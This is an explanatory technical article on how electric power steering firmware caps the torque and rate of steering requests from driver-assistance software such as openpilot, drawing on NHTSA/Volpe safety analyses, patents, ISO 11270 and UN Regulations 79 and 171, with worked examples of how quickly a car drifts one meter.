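# How power steering firmware limits the steering that driver-assistance software can request

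## The parts of a steering-assistance system

Electric power steering (EPS) uses an electric motor to help the driver turn a car's front wheels. A small computer, the EPS control unit, sets how hard the motor pushes. It runs the steering firmware, which is software from the carmaker or its steering supplier. In many cars, the control unit also accepts steering requests, which are electronic messages from driver-assistance software such as lane centering. The firmware carries out each request only within its own limits, whichever device sent it. These limits are especially important for add-on systems, which owners install after buying the car and which may steer with a neural network that the carmaker did not write or test.

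### How electric power steering works

When a driver turns the steering wheel, a sensor measures the torque, or twisting force, that the driver's hands apply. The control unit uses that measurement and the car's speed to compute how much help to give. The motor adds its torque to the driver's, and the combined torque passes through the steering gear to the front wheels. The motor may sit at the steering column or at the rack, the toothed bar that pushes the wheels left and right. *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, a US Department of Transportation paper by Becker, Brewer and colleagues, treats a lasting mechanical connection between the driver and the road wheels as a key element of the design. If the motor fails, the driver can still steer, with more effort. Steer-by-wire cars do without this connection in normal operation and carry the driver's input to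 the wheels as electronic signals.

Nothing in this arrangement obliges the motor to wait for the driver. The control unit computes a torque and the motor delivers it, so the computation can include a contribution from elsewhere. In simplified form:

motor torque = assistance (from driver torque and speed) + requested torque

When the driver's hands rest lightly on the wheel, the power assistance is close to zero, and the torque that the driver-assistance software requests can turn the wheels by itself. Becker and colleagues mention crosswind compensation as an example of steering that does not depend on the driver's input. Lane centering uses the same motor.

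The motor is also strong enough to be dangerous. comma.ai, the company behind the add-on system openpilot, estimates its power at about one horsepower (roughly 750 watts) and warns that it can twist the steering wheel harder than a driver can. The motor needs this strength to turn the tires when the car is barely moving. Steering on a highway takes only a small fraction of that effort, so the motor has far more torque than it needs at the speeds where a sudden turn would do the most harm. comma.ai says that almost no car ever overpowers its driver, and credits the engineering inside the steering unit.

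### Stock systems and openpilot

A car's stock system is the lane-keeping or lane-centering function it has when it leaves the factory. A camera finds the lane, and the carmaker's software calculates a correction and sends a steering request to the EPS. According to the project notes for *opendbc*, comma.ai's software library for communicating with cars, software can operate the steering, gas and brakes in most cars since 2016, because carmakers added this capability for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control.

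openpilot is the main public example of an add-on that uses this opening. It is open-source software, and it runs on a small windshield-mounted computer with two cameras facing the road and one facing the driver. A car-specific cable, the harness, connects the device to two of the car's internal networks and splits one of them, so that openpilot's messages can take the place of the stock system's. The steering motor, its control unit and the steering firmware all stay as they were.

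On every supported car, openpilot takes over lane centering. On many models it can also take over the gas and brakes, but on others, including the 2023–25 Honda Accord and the Chrysler Pacifica, the stock cruise control still controls speed. comma.ai's list of *Supported Cars* had 332 entries in July 2026, each covering a model over a range of years. The company now advertises more than 350 models from 27 brands.

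On September 21, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened an investigation covering an estimated 30,000 comma devices, as Lambert reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026). It followed five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the car's own lane, two of them fatal. According to the agency, the comma device was running in more than one of the crashes, and the data examined so far suggest that openpilot may have failed to detect the vehicles ahead or respond to them adequately. A steering limit does not make a car brake, so any protection the steering firmware gives is against a different kind of error.

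### One request, from camera to front wheels

When a car with openpilot engaged comes to a gentle left bend, its road cameras send images to a neural network, a program whose behavior comes from training on examples instead of from hand-written rules. The network outputs a desired path and the steering action that would start the car along it. openpilot expresses that action as a curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the turn, so a bend with a radius of 500 meters has a curvature of 0.002 per meter. A conventional program, the controller, then converts the curvature into the kind of request this particular car accepts.

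Hand-written code used to do more of this work. In 2021 openpilot's network predicted where the car should be, and a separate optimizer worked out how to get there smoothly. The optimizer used model predictive control (MPC), which searches possible steering over the next few seconds for the sequence that best meets a set of stated criteria. According to comma.ai's 2025 release notes for *openpilot 0.10*, the company first removed the steering optimizer from the software in the car but kept it in training, where it supplied the correct answers for the network to learn. Version 0.10 removed it from training as well.

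The driving network in version 0.11, from 2026, learned from a neural-network simulator that comma.ai had trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, according to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*. The software still detects lane lines, but only to draw them on the screen. Steering now depends on what the network has learned, and there are fewer hand-written steps that a programmer could check for mistakes. The limits further down the chain are therefore more important than they were in 2021.

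The controller sends the request over the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, the shared wiring over which a car's control units exchange short messages. Every unit receives every message and uses an identifier at the front to tell what the message contains. In classic CAN, the identifier doesn't prove which device sent the message. Unless the carmaker has added some form of authentication, the EPS therefore cannot distinguish an add-on's well-formed request from the stock system's.

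A steering request contains little data. In the Honda Civic, one of the first two cars that openpilot supported, the message is five bytes long and holds a torque value between −3,840 and 3,840, a flag that turns the request on or off, a counter, and a checksum that lets the receiver detect a corrupted message. The torque value has no unit, and the number of newton-meters it produces at the wheel depends on the steering firmware.

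The EPS control unit receives the message, and its firmware checks it, limits it and passes the result to the motor. The motor turns the steering gear, which turns the front wheels, and the car begins to take the bend. By then, new images have arrived and the controller has sent more requests. The controller runs 100 times a second, according to comma.ai's 2021 description.

### Torque control and angle control

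The Civic's message is an example of torque control: the request specifies a twisting force, and nothing in it specifies where the wheel should end up. The sending software has to close that gap itself by measuring the steering angle and correcting the torque as it goes. Early versions of openpilot used a proportional-integral controller, which computes

torque = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt

where e is the difference between the desired and the measured angle, and Kp and Ki are constants tuned for the car. The Kp term pushes harder the further the wheel is from its target. The Ki term grows for as long as an error persists, which lets the controller hold a line against a steady disturbance such as a sloping road.

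Under angle control, the request specifies a wheel angle or a path curvature, and the EPS finds the torque needed to reach it. The feedback loop therefore runs in the manufacturer's unit rather than in the add-on.

The two interfaces need different kinds of limit. On a torque-control car, the natural limit is a maximum torque, and openpilot can display its request as a percentage of that maximum. According to comma.ai's notes for *openpilot 0.11*, angle-control cars have no such percentage because the largest permitted angle can change with speed. For those cars, the display compares the car's lateral (sideways) acceleration with the maximum available.

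Speed matters so much because lateral acceleration equals speed squared times curvature, a = v²κ. A turn with a radius of 200 meters produces 0.5 m/s² at 10 meters per second (22 mph), which passengers would barely feel. At 30 meters per second (67 mph), the same turn produces 4.5 m/s², nine times as much. A fixed limit on steering angle would be either too tight to be useful in town or far too loose on the highway.

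A cap on requested torque also roughly caps the force the driver has to overcome. An angle controller, by contrast, tends to push harder when something, such as the driver's hands, holds the wheel away from its target. How easily the driver can overcome it then depends on how much torque the EPS allows the angle controller to use and how soon the EPS detects an override, meaning the driver's attempt to take the steering back.

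### Where a limit can sit

Between the neural network and the front wheels there are three places where software can cut a request down or block it.

| Place | Who writes the software | What the limit acts on |
|---|---|---|
| openpilot's main software | comma.ai and outside contributors | The request, before it becomes a CAN message |
| openpilot's safety firmware | comma.ai and outside contributors | Each message on its way to the car |
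| Steering firmware in the EPS | The carmaker or its steering supplier | The torque that the motor delivers |

comma.ai's guide *What is a car port?* shows where its own two sets of limits sit in the code. The main software keeps "limits for actuation" in a file for each brand of car, next to that brand's other constants. The safety firmware has separate files, also one per brand, with their own automated tests. It runs on the panda, a microcontroller board that forms the bridge between openpilot's main computer and the CAN bus. The panda starts up silent and sends nothing to the car until openpilot selects a safety mode, and after that it blocks messages that break the rules for that mode.

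So the panda still enforces its rules if the neural network has a fault or even if the main computer crashes. But the rules are part of the add-on, and they can be changed. openpilot is open source, and people publish modified versions of it. comma.ai's documentation page on *Safety* sets conditions for versions that change the safety code.

The steering firmware is part of the car and applies whichever version of openpilot is running. Some of its effects may be visible in how openpilot performs on different cars. According to comma.ai's list of *Supported Cars*, openpilot can center the 2017–18 Chrysler Pacifica in its lane at speeds down to 9 mph, but the 2019–20 model only down to 39 mph. Since the add-on is the same, the most likely explanation is that the two cars accept different steering requests.

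### Level 2, ISO 26262 and ASIL

SAE International, a standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. openpilot is a level 2 system, which means it both steers and controls the vehicle's speed, while the driver watches the road and must be ready to take over immediately. comma.ai's *Safety* page calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient" for using openpilot safely.

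People are poor at monitoring a machine when they seldom have to intervene. Becker and colleagues account for this by dividing level 2 into "Level 2 (Engaged)", where the system can ensure that the driver is paying attention, and "Level 2 (Not Engaged)", where it cannot. The distinction matters for power steering because an ordinary EPS that detects a serious fault in itself may shut off its assistance and leave the driver with mechanical steering, which is safe only if someone is ready to steer.

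ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, which concerns harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Analysts rate each hazard by severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (how likely the driver is to avoid the harm). Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A for the least critical hazards to D for the most critical, and higher levels require more rigorous engineering. comma.ai has written that electric power steering requires ASIL D and that the panda is not an ASIL D device. Its *Safety* page says that openpilot's developers "observe" ISO 26262 guidelines, which is a weaker claim than an ASIL rating.

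The analysis by Becker and colleagues includes the hazard of unintended lateral motion, defined as the car moving sideways further than, faster than, or in the opposite direction to what the driver "or another vehicle system controller" commanded. Read literally, this definition excludes the case where a lane-centering system sends a wrong request and the EPS carries it out accurately. The EPS has not malfunctioned, so its fault detection will not catch the error. A limit on the size and speed of the response can at least contain the error, because it applies to correct and incorrect requests alike.

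openpilot's developers state the same aim as one of their two main safety requirements: the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. If the steering firmware already guarantees that, the add-on needs less safety code of its own, and a mistake by the neural network becomes something that an attentive driver can correct. If the firmware guarantees it only on some cars, or only at some speeds, the add-on has to supply the rest with hardware and software of a lower grade. The question is therefore one of degree: how much of the safety of learned steering can rest on a limit that the learned system cannot change?

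## What the steering firmware does with a request

Carmakers and their suppliers keep most production steering firmware secret, so outsiders have to infer what it does from government analyses of generic systems, patents, alert texts and the way cars respond on the road. These sources suggest a chain of eight steps, though a particular car may merge some of them, reorder them or leave one out.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Hazard it addresses |
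|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the message | Steering request, checksum, counter, time of arrival | A usable request, or none | Steering on corrupted or stale data |
| 2. Check the car's state | Usable request, vehicle speed, fault flags | Permission or rejection | Steering in conditions outside the function's design |
| 3. Cap the size | Permitted request, vehicle speed | A request no larger than the ceiling | The car moving sideways too far |
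| 4. Cap the rate of change | Capped request, previous output | A request that changes gradually | The car moving sideways too suddenly |
| 5. Give way to the driver | Driver torque | A lower ceiling | A driver unable to take the steering back |
| 6. Add normal assistance | Limited request, assistance torque | A single command to the motor | Driver and software working against each other |
| 7. Monitor the result | Motor command, motor current and position | A match, or a fault | The motor departing from its command |
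| 8. Shut off on a fault | Fault signal | Reduced or no motor torque, and a warning | A faulty unit that goes on steering |

### The hazards NHTSA and Volpe identified

The most detailed public account of what can go wrong comes from the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a US Department of Transportation research center, working with NHTSA. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System* (Becker, Nasser and colleagues, 2018) supplies the ASIL ratings and safety goals that the earlier conference paper by Becker and colleagues left for a separate report. It assesses a hypothetical EPS that can carry out steering requests from other systems and can also steer the rear wheels, a feature not every car has.

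The team searched for hazards in two ways. In a hazard and operability study, they listed 27 functions of the system and applied seven guidewords to each, such as "more than intended", "incorrect direction" and "not requested". This gave 150 malfunctions, 91 of which could endanger the car. They also used systems-theoretic process analysis, which looks for situations in which a controller's command becomes unsafe. For the command that sets the motor's torque, they combined three states of the driver's steering, three speed conditions and four states of outside requests, including two systems requesting opposite directions at once. They found 50 unsafe commands in all, 29 of them to the power-steering motor.

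They merged the results into four hazards for the whole car and rated each one across 26 driving situations. They used the worst rating as the hazard's ASIL and derived a safety goal from each hazard.

| Hazard | ASIL | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended sideways motion or rotation | D | Prevent unintended self-steering in any direction |
| Insufficient sideways motion or rotation | C | Provide the correct level of assistance |
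| Unintended loss of steering assistance | B | Prevent that loss |
| Slower response because of rear-wheel drag | A | Prevent that drag |

The D rating is based on cases such as driving at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic. A crash there could kill, drivers spend more than a tenth of their time in such conditions, and the analysts judged the situation very difficult to control. Their example for insufficient steering is a busy country road at 40 to 100 km/h. Severity and exposure are just as high, but the driver still has some steering and the speed is moderate, so controllability is one class better and the rating drops to C. If controllability were another class better, "simply controllable", the rating in the ISO 26262 table would be B.

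By the same logic, if a limit kept every wrong steering action easy to correct, the standard would require less rigor of the software that sends the requests. The Volpe analyses don't establish that any limit keeps every wrong action easy to correct.

Becker and colleagues leave the question open. They assume that the other vehicle systems work correctly, and they explicitly exclude wrong requests from lane centering. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) covers that subject separately, as does *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a synthesis of the whole project.

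Brewer and colleagues list five hazards for lane centering:

- too little steering, so that the car drifts out of its lane
- too much steering, so that the system drives the car out of its lane
- an unexpected loss of lane centering
- a muddled handover between the driver and the system
- interference with other vehicle systems

The lane-centering analysis defines the hazard of too much steering without assuming any limit on the torque that lane centering can command, so it doesn't rely on the EPS to contain bad requests. The EPS analysis assumes that the requests are good. Each assumption makes sense for designing one system at a time. But an add-on such as openpilot depends on the EPS to cap its requests, and neither analysis counts that cap as a safeguard.

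The 125 requirements that Becker and colleagues derive also set no explicit ceiling on the torque that another system may request. The closest one requires the motor's output to stay within a tolerance band that depends on the driving situation. Becker and colleagues present the list as an illustration, not as NHTSA policy, and leave many of the numbers "to be determined". They also note that no US federal standard sets minimum performance for steering systems.

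### Steps 1 and 2: checking the message and the car's state

Becker and colleagues want the EPS to check steering requests from other systems for validity and correctness. They define such checks for the signal from the steering-wheel torque sensor, which is valid if it arrives as sent, correct if its value is within range, and rational if it does not contradict earlier or related signals. They also ask the sending system to run these checks before it sends the message.

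The firmware uses the checksum and counter in the Honda message to check that the message is valid. A counter that sticks or jumps indicates a repeated or missing message. A time limit handles the case where messages stop arriving. Without one, the motor could keep applying the last torque requested if the sender crashed.

A well-formed message from an unexpected device passes all of these checks. Becker and colleagues therefore add a requirement against unauthorized access to the EPS's calculations and command paths. If the EPS detects such access, it should switch off all assistance and show a red warning light. Their list of things that can disturb signals on the car's network includes "a malicious intruder or aftermarket component". An EPS that met this requirement strictly would block openpilot. The cars that openpilot can steer evidently accept its messages, so their firmware either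 lacks such a check or has one that openpilot's messages pass.

The firmware may reject a valid request if the car is moving too slowly or too fast, the function is switched off, or some other input is missing. The different minimum speeds of the two Chrysler Pacifica generations are probably an example of a speed condition.

Tessie's *EPASTP_a229_dirTorqueMia*, a page from a Tesla app company, reproduces a Model Y alert caused by a missing input. The alert occurs when the steering unit stops receiving the torque message from the drive inverter, which controls the car's drive motor. The listed impact is "External Angle Controller is inhibited". Nothing appears on the driver's display, and the page lists no loss of ordinary power steering. The steering unit therefore appears to stop accepting outside control, even if the steering request itself is flawless, while it continues to help the driver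 steer. Tessie puts the alert's incidence below 0.01%.

Many cars have a parking function that may use high torque, so at this step the firmware has to confine that torque to low speeds. Becker and colleagues therefore assign ASIL D to the vehicle-speed signal and only ASIL A to the brake-pedal signal. They suggest that the EPS could compare vehicle speed with engine speed to detect errors in either reading.

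### Steps 3 to 5: size, rate and driver torque

The best public descriptions of the limits are in patents. *System and method for providing a variable limit* (Radabaugh, 2019) describes a design for FCA US, the maker of Chrysler cars, and explains the reasoning behind a variable limit. The patent gives no torque values, and the company may not have used this design in production.

Radabaugh lets the limit on steering assistance change from moment to moment, because any fixed limit is a compromise. Assistance that is too weak can only nudge the driver and cannot always hold the lane. Stronger assistance can follow a curve, but the driver needs a lot of force to override it and feels as if they are fighting the car.

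In his main example, a module inside the EPS calculates the ceiling from the driver's torque on the wheel, the vehicle's speed and a sensor that detects hands on the wheel. The EPS applies the driver-assistance controller's request in full if it is below the ceiling, and otherwise applies only the ceiling.

The patent doesn't specify how the ceiling varies with speed. It should probably fall as speed rises, because the sideways acceleration from a given turn grows with the square of speed. Ordinary power assistance already decreases with speed. Becker and colleagues want less of it at high speed to avoid oversteering, and they mention 100 km/h as a threshold that some manufacturers consider.

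In Radabaugh, the EPS also limits how fast its torque changes. It ramps torque up slowly to avoid startling the driver, and ramps it down faster so that the driver doesn't have to fight it. A separate diagnostic can check the size of the incoming request, how fast it changes, or both, and filter out out-of-range values.

If the firmware rejects an excessive request in the middle of a bend, the car loses its automatic steering there. Trimming the request keeps the car turning with less force than requested, but possibly in the wrong direction. A designer might reasonably trim requests moderately over the limit and reject values that no working controller would send.

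In the patent, the ceiling on the steering that software can request falls as the driver's torque rises, but it never reaches zero. A driver can steer around a pothole, and when they relax, the system brings the car back to the center of the lane without having switched off. The system may disable itself only in an emergency maneuver, which it detects when steering power, meaning torque multiplied by the speed at which the wheel turns, crosses a threshold. A quick swerve can cross that threshold when a firm, steady grip does not. For example, a torque of 5 newton-meters (N·m) produces 20 watts if the driver is turning the wheel at 4 radians per second, but none if the wheel isn't moving.

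When the hand sensor detects no hands on the wheel, the firmware raises the torque ceiling. This helps a correctly working system hold its lane without the driver, but it also allows a wrong request the most torque when the driver is least prepared to resist it.

The EPS also sends the limit it is currently applying back to the driver-assistance controller to prevent windup. Without this information, the integral term in a controller such as openpilot's early one keeps growing while the EPS reduces the request, and the car may overshoot when the driver lets go.

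### Steps 6 to 8: combining, monitoring and shutting off

The firmware next combines the limited request with the assistance it gives the driver, in the simplest case by adding the two torques. Becker and colleagues also call for an arbitration strategy that defines in advance what the EPS does when the driver's steering conflicts with a request from a safety-relevant system.

Whether the driver can override the software can depend on the function. Radabaugh's patent gives the driver priority over lane keeping, but a manufacturer might decide otherwise for an emergency steering function that is avoiding a collision. Volpe's first list of hazards included a driver's command overriding an active safety system. The analysts later merged that hazard into those of too much and too little steering.

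Once the motor is running, the EPS can compare the motor's behavior with the command. It measures the motor's current, which indicates torque, and the position of the rotor, the part that turns. Becker and colleagues require checks on both measurements.

They also describe a three-level scheme for monitoring the computer itself, which uses a second processor:

1. The main processor does each calculation twice, by different methods, and compares the answers.
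2. The second processor collects the inputs independently, repeats the calculation in its own way and compares its answer with the main processor's.
3. The second processor puts random test questions to the main one and checks the replies against known answers.

A mismatch at any level counts as a fault. The second processor can shut down the main processor but cannot steer the car. A bad request passes all three levels because both processors calculate the same incorrect steering from it.

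When the EPS detects an internal fault, it enters a safe state. Becker and colleagues list three examples: assistance only at low speeds, rear-wheel steering off with the wheels straight, and no assistance at all. The last resembles the hazard of unexpectedly losing assistance, except that the EPS can withdraw its torque gradually and warn the driver. It must reset and pass a self-test before leaving a safe state.

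Some manufacturers reportedly consider timings such as 100 milliseconds to reach a safe state after a fault in the control algorithm and 200 milliseconds for a controlled shutdown after a software failure. At 30 meters per second (67 mph), a car travels 3 meters in 100 milliseconds and 6 meters in 200.

Shutting down the EPS motor is itself a hazard during lane centering. Brewer and colleagues point out that if lane centering steers only through the EPS, a single fault that disables the motor can disable lane centering too.

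### The chain as a formula

The first six steps fit into four lines for a torque-control car. The firmware repeats them in every cycle:

C = min( C₀(v), k / |d| )

u = g · clip(r, −C, +C)

q = q_prev + clip(u − q_prev, −Δ, +Δ)

motor torque = A(d, v) + q

Here r is the requested torque, v is the vehicle's speed and d is the driver's torque. The function clip(x, a, b) returns x if it lies between a and b, and otherwise returns the nearer bound.

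The first line sets the ceiling C. C₀(v) is the highest torque the firmware permits at the current speed. The term k/|d| lowers the ceiling as the driver pushes harder, where k is a constant the designer chooses. Radabaugh calls his limit "inversely proportional" to driver torque, but taken literally that would make the ceiling infinite when the driver lets go, so the formula also needs C₀(v). Real firmware may well store the ceiling as a table of values. Becker and colleagues want the EPS to check, at each startup, any table it uses to set the motor's current.

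The second line applies the ceiling. The gate g is 1 if the request passes the checks on the message and the car's state, and 0 otherwise. The third line limits how far the output q can move from its previous value, q_prev. The largest permitted change, Δ, is bigger when the torque is shrinking than when it is growing. The last line adds ordinary power assistance, A.

The rate limit comes after the ceiling, so a drop in the ceiling doesn't reach the motor immediately. If the driver pushes back and the ceiling falls, the torque q has to ramp down to the new ceiling. The downward rate determines how long the driver has to work against the excess torque, which is a good reason to make it fast.

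In a car where the driver-assistance software requests an angle or curvature instead of a torque, the firmware would cap the request and its rate of change, then calculate the torque needed to follow the capped request. It would also need a separate cap on that torque.

### One oversized request

Suppose a car is traveling at 30 meters per second with the driver's hands resting lightly on the wheel. A faulty controller suddenly requests 8 N·m of torque to the left and keeps requesting it. The message is well formed and the function is on, so the request passes the first two steps.

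The values in this example are invented. At this speed the ceiling is 3 N·m. The output can grow by up to 5 N·m per second and shrink by up to 20 N·m per second. The constant k is 3, so a driver torque of 3 N·m lowers the ceiling to 1 N·m. Power assistance equals the driver's torque. The firmware runs every 10 milliseconds. Becker and colleagues report that some manufacturers are considering this cycle time. After 0.8 seconds, the driver pushes to the right with 3 N·m.

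| Time (s) | Driver torque (N·m) | Ceiling (N·m) | Request after limits (N·m) | Assistance (N·m) | Motor torque (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 left | 0 | 0.5 left |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3 | 3 left | 0 | 3 left |
| 0.8 | 3 right | 1 | 3 left | 3 right | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3 right | 1 | 1 left | 3 right | 2 right |

A tenth of a second after the fault, the motor applies only 0.5 N·m. It reaches the ceiling after 0.6 seconds and stays there, as it would even if the request were 80 N·m. When the driver steers against it, the power assistance immediately cancels what remains of the request. A tenth of a second later, the motor is helping the driver, and together they apply 5 N·m to the right.

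Without the limits, the request would have contributed 8 N·m to the left and the assistance 3 N·m to the right, so the motor would have applied 5 N·m to the left. The driver's 3 N·m to the right would have reduced that to 2 N·m, and the car would have kept turning left.

The limits didn't remove the error, though, and the motor steered left for most of a second before the driver acted. Whether the driver could still recover depends on how far the car moved in that time and how quickly a typical driver responds.

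The firmware would have limited a correct request in the same way. If the road had bent sharply enough to require 8 N·m, the motor would still have stopped at 3 N·m, and the car would have run wide unless the driver added the rest. A lower limit protects against wrong steering but increases the number of situations in which the system cannot follow the road.

### Why a limit inside the EPS is stronger

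Radabaugh allows for putting the limit module in the driver-assistance controller, but argues that putting it in the EPS gives "better safety integrity" because the EPS is typically the higher-level system.

The electric power steering (EPS) unit drives the motor, so it can work out how fast it is turning the wheels from its own current and rotor-position readings. A device outside the EPS has to rely on what the car broadcasts, usually a signal from the steering-angle sensor. Carmakers did not design that signal for an outside device to base a safety limit on. If the signal freezes while the wheel is turning, the device calculates a turning rate of zero and does not limit the steering.

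The ratings in the Volpe analysis support this. Becker and colleagues treat the steering-angle sensor as a secondary check and rate its requirements ASIL A. They rate the requirements for measuring the rotor's position ASIL C and D, and those for the motor-current readings ASIL B to D. A real car may have a better angle sensor than the generic one in the analysis, because stability control often uses the sensor too. An add-on developer would still have to find out how the sensor fails on every supported model.

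The EPS also applies its limit to every request and can cut the current to the motor, whereas an outside device can only restrict the messages that pass through it or, as a last resort, stop sending. A limit in the EPS can also share the redundant calculations and fault detection that the unit needs anyway to reach ASIL D.

The EPS depends on other units for some of its inputs. In Volpe's generic design, the brake and stability controller sends the EPS the vehicle speed over the car's network. If that signal is wrong and the EPS doesn't detect the error, the firmware will apply the limit for the wrong speed.

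## How much steering a driver can correct in time

If the software steers wrongly, the driver must notice the error, decide what to do, turn the wheel and wait for the car to respond. The designer has to set the ceiling and the rate limit so that the car moves only a little sideways in that time.

The same 3 newton-meters of steering torque can turn one car gently and another sharply, depending on the tires, the steering geometry and the speed. Published limits therefore cap the car's lateral acceleration, in m/s², and its lateral jerk, which is how fast that acceleration changes, in m/s³. Each manufacturer then has to convert those limits into torques or angles for its own steering.

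The steering angles are small at highway speed. At 30 meters per second, a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² means a turn with a 300-meter radius. A car with 2.7 meters between its axles makes that turn with its front wheels turned about half a degree, or about 8 degrees at the steering wheel if the steering ratio is 15 to 1. Tire slip adds a little to the angle needed. At half the speed, the same acceleration takes about 31 degrees at the steering wheel.

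### The figures in ISO 11270 and the UN regulations

ISO 11270 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2014) covers systems that help a driver stay in the lane on highways and similar roads. It requires that the lateral acceleration caused by a lane-keeping action not exceed 3 m/s², and it recommends that the jerk, averaged over half a second, stay within 5 m/s³. The stated reason for both limits is that the driver must be able to use the system safely in all situations. Drivers must also be able to override the system by turning the wheel, and the system must fade out smoothly when it stops steering.

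The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts negotiations on international vehicle rules. Its *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), on steering equipment, makes both figures mandatory for lane keeping. It also requires that the driver never need more than 50 newtons of force at the steering wheel to override the system. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), also from UNECE, covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and keeps all three figures.

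| | ISO 11270 (2014) | UN Regulation 79 (2018 text) | UN Regulation 171 (2024 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Lane keeping | Steering equipment, including lane keeping | Combined steering and speed assistance |
| Lateral acceleration, cars | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s², with exceptions |
| Lateral jerk, half-second average | 5 m/s³ (recommended) | 5 m/s³ | 5 m/s³ |
| Override | By turning the wheel | At most 50 N | At most 50 N |
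| First warning for hands off the wheel | – | Within 15 s | After 5 s, or 10 s if the eyes are on the road |

Fifty newtons is roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. At the rim of a steering wheel 38 centimeters across, it produces a torque of 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 N·m, about three times what the driver applied in the earlier example of an oversized request. The 50 N figure is an upper bound on effort, with no time limit, so it doesn't show that a driver who can push that hard will do so soon enough.

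The 3 m/s² is also an upper bound. Under Regulation 79, the manufacturer declares its own maximum, which can be anywhere from 0.8 to 3 m/s² for a car traveling at 100 to 130 km/h. A legal lane-keeping system can therefore be less than a third as strong as the limit allows. The system may exceed its declared maximum by up to 0.3 m/s², as long as it stays within 3 m/s².

Regulation 171 allows a car to exceed 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration in a bend, for example to avoid holding up traffic, if the system shows the driver what is coming, no inattention warning is active, the car is within the speed limit the system has detected, and its behavior remains predictable and controllable. In a lane change, the system should add no more than 1.5 m/s² to what the bend requires, and the total should stay within 3.5 m/s².

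UNECE sets no numerical limit for failures. The manufacturer must design the system so that the driver can control whatever it does, including when it fails, and must account for the driver's reaction time. The regulation lists five strategies, including limiting the steering output and monitoring the driver. The approval authority then judges the manufacturer's explanation.

Approval therefore applies to the complete function, and the manufacturer decides which control unit enforces each limit. A car could meet both regulations with a camera unit that never requests more than 3 m/s² and an EPS that would carry out a larger request. An add-on that replaces the camera unit removes any limits that unit enforced, leaving only those in the steering firmware.

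### Where the figures are law

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. UN regulations bind the countries that have joined a 1958 agreement on vehicle rules and apply the regulation in question. Members include the EU countries, the United Kingdom and Japan. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, counted 45 parties applying Regulation 79 at a vote on a 2019 proposal. Its *UN R171* lists 61 parties applying Regulation 171 at a later vote. The EU added Regulation 171 to its vehicle approval law from September 1, 2025, according to NQA's *EU Regulation 2025/1122* (2025).

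The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement, and there appears to be no federal limit on the lateral acceleration, jerk or override force of a steering-assistance system. Federal standard No. 204 covers the steering control, but it limits how far a crash may push it toward the driver. In a final rule, NHTSA (2026) exempted cars certified to the frontal-crash requirements of another standard. The agency can still investigate a dangerous steering function and order a recall.

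A carmaker that sells the same model in Europe and America has a practical reason to follow the UN figures in both, but it is free to load different firmware for each market. China isn't bound by the UN figures either and is writing its own standard.

None of these rules applies directly to add-ons, because type approval covers the car as the manufacturer presents it, and owners install openpilot afterward. Regulation 171 does require manufacturers to protect the system's hardware and software against unauthorized changes, which may make it harder for add-ons to work with future European models. comma.ai follows the ISO figures voluntarily.

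### How long it takes to move one meter

Suppose a car is driving straight and the software suddenly steers it at the full 3 m/s². If the acceleration is there from the first instant, the sideways distance y after t seconds is

y = ½ · a · t²

Setting y to 1 meter gives t = √(2 ÷ 3) = 0.82 seconds.

A real steering system needs time to build up. If the acceleration rises steadily at 5 m/s³, the calculation has two stages:

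1. The acceleration reaches 3 m/s² after 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 seconds. By then the car is moving sideways at ½ × 5 × 0.6² = 0.9 m/s and has covered ⅙ × 5 × 0.6³ = 0.18 meters.
2. The remaining 0.82 meters take s seconds at a constant 3 m/s², so 0.82 = 0.9s + 1.5s². The solution is s = 0.50.

The total is 1.10 seconds. The calculation does not use forward speed, although at 30 meters per second the car also travels 33 meters down the road in that time.

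A footnote in comma.ai's *Safety* page gives a figure between the two results, 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation for a deviation of 1 meter. It cites ISO 11270 and the cruise-control standard ISO 15622 but doesn't show the calculation. The figure probably comes from the jerk rule, which limits the average over half a second to 5 m/s³. The acceleration may therefore change by no more than 2.5 m/s² in any half-second, but it can make that change instantly. The fastest motion that satisfies the rule jumps to 2.5 m/s², stays there for half a second and then jumps to 3. After the first half-second, the car has moved 0.31 meters and is drifting at 1.25 m/s. It covers the rest of the meter in another 0.38 seconds, for a total of 0.88 seconds, which rounds to 0.9. A constant 2.5 m/s² gives almost the same answer, 0.89 seconds.

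If that is where the figure comes from, 0.9 seconds is the worst case under the rule, and 1.10 seconds is closer to the time a car would take. A car would take about 1.7 seconds to move the same meter at 0.8 m/s², the weakest setting that Regulation 79 allows on the motorway.

The calculation so far assumes a straight road. In a bend, the car already uses part of the 3 m/s² limit to follow the road, and an error can steer it the opposite way. If the road curves left and requires 2 m/s², but the software switches to 3 m/s² to the right, the car accelerates outward at 5 m/s² relative to the lane without ever exceeding the limit. The jerk limit slows the change, so the car still takes 1.06 seconds to move the first meter off its path. After 2 seconds it is 5.8 meters off, compared with 4.4 meters on a straight road.

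### How late a correction can come

A typical American highway lane is about 3.7 meters wide, so a car 1.9 meters wide and centered in the lane has 0.9 meters on each side. A deviation of 1 meter puts the wheels over the line. The car is still moving outward at that point, and the driver has to stop that motion before they can reverse it.

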